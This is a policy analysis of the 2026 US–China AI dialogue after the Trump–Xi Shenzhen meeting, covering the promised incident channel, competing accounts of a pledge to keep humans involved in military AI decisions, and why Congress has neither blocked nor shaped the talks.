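Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an article by Abiri with a caption that still described the next dialogue as due that month. By 5 December neither government had announced a separate meeting of officials or published anything from one.

Officials may have met without announcing it, or Bessent may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Either way, the only public results of the dialogue so far are a promised channel and an expectation that the two sides will exchange test methods. There is no published definition of an incident and no report that either side has used the channel. Congress may therefore be tolerating a dialogue that has done little so far.

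### The promise about military AI

Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails" on AI. But they "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation to control SI and would not allow it.

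The next day Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account, which AsiaOne published. He described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These versions could mean very different things. Under the first, a person would have to take part each time a drone picked a target, which could rule out weapons that the Pentagon may want. Under the third, a general could order an attack and leave every later decision to software. The third version would change little for the United States, because a 2012 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

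It is also unclear whether China agrees that there was a deal. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention an agreement on military AI. There is much better evidence for the nuclear promise, which both governments announced in Lima.

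Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration" the same day. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's main points as reforming the United Nations, increasing fuel supplies, protecting officials from international courts and avoiding nuclear war, and does not include AI among them.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Chuck Schumer called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment" and "a betrayal of the United States". He complained that Trump had bowed to America's adversaries for a photograph. He may have meant to condemn everything Trump agreed to in Shenzhen, but he did not mention military AI in the quoted remarks. Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar wrote to Trump on his return about competing with Chinese open-weight models.

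There are no reports of a senator from either party attacking the promise to keep humans involved. Bessent's narrowest version of it would pass Banks's test as easily as the Lima promise did. Under the broadest version, a hawk could fairly complain that American forces would wait for human approval while Chinese forces secretly let machines decide. Perhaps members have not reacted because nobody has shown them a text.

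### No attempt to block the talks

No member of Congress appears to have proposed a bill or funding rider to stop the SI Dialogue or the incident channel, or to have formally demanded that Congress review them. Members were negotiating the annual defence act throughout the autumn and using it to restrict chip sales, so they could easily have added a clause requiring a report on the dialogue.

Members of Congress also know how to restrict contact with China when they want to, as they did with the Wolf Amendment, so their restraint this time is decent evidence that they could accept the SI Dialogue. But the dialogue is only about ten weeks old, and members spent much of that time campaigning for re-election. The Wolf Amendment came after years of complaints about China, and Congress could still turn against the dialogue once it has a budget and a list of Chinese participants.

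The silence probably means different things in the two parties. Democrats had no wish to protect Trump, and many had publicly asked for talks, so it is reasonable to read their silence as consent. Republicans' silence is harder to interpret. Banks and the Republicans in the Problem Solvers Caucus approved of talks in writing, and Daines did so in public. Others may have disliked the dialogue but kept quiet to avoid embarrassing a president of their own party just before an election.

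### Why the offers were so small

Trump's own preference is the most obvious explanation for what he offered in 2026, since he cited the American lead as his reason for resisting new guardrails. Berkowitz noted that Trump had called beating China the main thing that mattered in AI. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed human control.

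Trump's stated position seems to reflect what he wants rather than a fear of asking Congress. He took the same position at the United Nations, and his administration took it at the G20, where it could have been more flexible without asking Congress for anything. Kratsios's warning about global governance is also consistent with this.

Trump's offers are better evidence than his words of whether he was trying to avoid a fight with Congress, and they suggest he was not. He let China buy the H200 despite strong objections in Congress, where members of both parties want to restrict chip sales to China. He also resisted new guardrails, which many Democrats and some Republicans want, while members were writing letters to ask for them.

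Fear of Congress could still have influenced the administration. Republican leaders such as Mike Johnson did not want strict rules for American companies, and Trump would have needed Republican votes to carry out a serious mutual limit. The new chip controls in November may have been meant to pre-empt Congress, but that would be evidence of pressure over chips rather than AI safety. Nobody has reported that the administration drafted a bigger offer on AI safety and then reduced it after hearing from Congress.

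Congress's influence on Biden is less clear. He had imposed the chip controls himself, so he would probably have kept them out of the Geneva talks without pressure from Congress. His officials may have been more worried about Congress when they narrowed the science agreement.

China's refusal to join nuclear talks is some evidence that it would be reluctant to limit computing power. Trump has wanted three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons since his first term, but China has consistently refused because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Chinese negotiators could make the same argument about computing power, where China is also behind. A cap at today's levels would keep China in second place, so Beijing might demand chips or a higher limit for itself before agreeing.

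That is a reason to expect trouble if the United States proposes mutual limits, but Trump hasn't proposed any that we know of. Beijing was open to what he did propose. It accepted the American idea for an incident channel and called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's list goes further than anything the White House has announced. However, public enthusiasm doesn't commit Beijing to anything, and it might become less keen if Washington asked to inspect Chinese data centres.

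The difficulty of verification explains even less. It is a good reason not to sign a treaty on military AI now, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program approved a strike. But the two governments could agree without inspections on what counts as an AI incident and who should answer the phone. The September summit left both questions open. The seventeen senators had asked for work on verification, and an administration held back mainly by that problem would have been glad to start on it.

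Lack of time may explain some of the gaps. Negotiators had only a few days between the September trade talks and the announcement, and the person who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian said that was why specifics were left until November. This explanation becomes less plausible each time a summit ends without a definition.

The evidence suggests that Trump's own preference was the main reason for the small offers in 2026, though his position softened slightly that autumn. In September he was reluctant to add any guardrails, but in November he and Xi wanted at least minimum ones. Republicans lost control of Congress between those statements, and analysts quoted by The Korea Times thought he went to Shenzhen partly to improve his standing. Xi may have persuaded him, or he may just have wanted an agreement to announce. He didn't define the guardrails, so we can't tell whether he had changed his mind in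 practice.

### Offers that Congress has not had to judge

No administration has offered to share chips or AI models with China as part of an AI agreement, or to put any AI development under joint control. The H200 sales come closest, and members of Congress responded to them with the chip bills. The Congress that accepted an incident channel was therefore already opposing technology sharing, so a president cannot infer from its tolerance of talks that it would accept more.

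Even shared safety work remains largely untested, because there is no public record that officials have begun to exchange testing methods. The two promises about humans and weapons went further than talks, but neither committed the United States to let anyone check its compliance or placed any obligation on American companies.

The next round could easily be more difficult. In his Caixin article, Abiri suggested that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would involve the talks in the debate over domestic regulation. Trump could promise Xi that American companies would test their models, but the US testing scheme is voluntary, so he would have to rely on the companies to comply or ask Congress for a law.

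The incident channel could run into the same problem. If Washington agreed to report serious incidents to Beijing within a day, American officials would first have to find out about them. Banks has already asked whether companies should have to report some of them. A law requiring such reports would give members their first real vote on something the dialogue needed, though many could support it without caring whether Beijing was notified.
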